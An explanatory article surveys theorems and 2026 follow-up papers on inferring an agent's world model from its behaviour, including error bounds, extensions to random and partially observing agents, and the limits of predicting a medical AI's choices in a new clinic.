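Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If this holds for goals with up to n steps in sequence, and P is the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

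$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.35 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.07 with 100 steps and 0.02 with 1,000. With 1,000 steps, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could would reveal the probability to within 0.07. Rare events are harder to pin down. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent need not know whether the event ever happens.

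Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach on the very next step, an observer can't infer any limit on a transition probability from its behaviour. To get champagne on the next pull, the agent needs to know which of two levers is more likely to pay, but not how likely either is. Longer goals force it to compare a lever's chance of paying with a number. The count r then serves the same purpose as the wheel with known odds that separated belief from taste.

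The researchers tested a simplified method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these agents. The recovered model's average error was still small, and it fell roughly as one over the square root of n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent is competent. An agent that was badly wrong about the lever would fail the competence test. Suppose it believes that the lever pays 20% of the time. It switches buttons at r = 4, and at r = 5 it bets on five successes or fewer. That bet wins 25% of the time, while the other would have won 75% of the time.

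Richens and colleagues offer a variant for a mistaken agent. The observer assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the world, whether or not that model is true. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, with the same error bound. In the example it gives a figure close to 0.2, and an observer who knows the lever's true rate can see that the agent is mistaken. But the observer can't check this assumption about the agent's planning from the bets alone either.

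### Replies and extensions from 2026

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any real agent meets the original assumption. They prove that a suboptimal agent that reacts only to its current state must fail almost completely at some long enough goal. They therefore test one transition at a time and certify those where the agent's bets agree with the known probability.

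In a maze with 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. It often went round in circles when the task used a pen and paper on uncertified transitions. But to certify a transition, the observer needs its true probability or a good estimate, so the method can only check an agent's knowledge of places the observer already understands.

Lu and colleagues show that, outside those places, an observer can always construct a false model of the world under which a failing agent looks competent. The agent that bets on five successes or fewer might believe that the lever gives a reward 20% of the time, or it might be bad at arithmetic.

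*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent allowed to do worse could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also finds simpler questions for agents that don't randomise, in which the observer asks whether the agent would rather aim for a run of successes or a run of failures. If it prefers one champagne to three empty pulls in a row, but two empty pulls in a row to one champagne, the success rate must lie between 0.32 and 0.38. With these questions, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

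The extension also covers agents that can't see the whole state of the world, which is surprising, since such an agent might see nothing at all. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to what really happens, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. With no time limit, it can do so by wandering at random, and it only has to know which bet to make at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent sees, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Adding a penalty for delay might also make the result false.

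*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee on every goal with a limit on the agent's average loss. It shows that even-odds bets are not enough for agents with a partial view, because an agent that should give an event a 60% chance and one that should give it 90% both bet that it will happen. The observer can estimate the probability by offering a choice between a bet on the event and lotteries with known odds, as with the wheel. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if the agent makes no mistakes, and at most 0.15 if it loses an average of 1% of the success it could have had.

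An observer would learn far less from a single goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates that an optimal policy for one goal contains n log m bits of information about the world, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With one state and two levers, that is one bit. With 20 states and five actions, it is about 46 bits, while the world has up to 2,000 transition probabilities to describe.

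Many of these results also assume that the observer can see the agent's exact choice probabilities. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each showed only one sampled action. It poses the problem for a related theorem about recovering an agent's model of cause and effect.

### Predicting an agent in a new setting

Often the observer can't test an agent on new goals before it starts work in a different setting. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt calculate how much the agent's past behaviour reveals in that case. They assume that the agent maximises a known measure of success, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it. Its beliefs about other settings are unknown.

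The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40 of every 100 patients have a certain level of blood pressure. A works for all 40 of these patients, and B works for 20 of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives every patient that level of blood pressure. An observer might expect the AI to choose A there.

But the AI has never seen how the other 60 patients respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. It may believe that A would work for none of them and B for all. By its own reckoning, A would then cure 40% of patients and B 80%. It may equally believe the reverse, which gives A 100% and B 20%. The advantage that it sees in A could therefore be anything from

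$$0.4-0.8=-0.4\qquad\text{to}\qquad 1-0.2=0.8$$

Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Both extremes fit everything the AI has done, however long the observer has watched.

The range depends on how unusual the new setting is. If a share z of the original patients already had that blood pressure, and the treatments worked on them at the same rates, A's lowest possible advantage would be 1.5z − 1, so the observer could rule out B if z were above two thirds.

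Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about the original setting may be wrong by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probabilities, the lowest possible advantage of A falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the AI pursues its own idea of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases that doctors count as healthy, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that the advantage is at least −0.64. If the AI learns that blood pressure has changed, but the observer doesn't know how the AI thinks it changed, past behaviour rules out nothing.

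Even in the original setting, an observer can't infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. By one common test, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never infer from an AI's behaviour that it believes its decisions fail this test, or that it believes they come close to passing.

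Watching the AI in more than one setting narrows the range of explanations for its choices, as long as it has accurate beliefs about each setting. In the clinic, giving it accurate beliefs would mean letting it see how some of the other 60 patients respond to each treatment while taking the second drug, the medical version of a forced trial.
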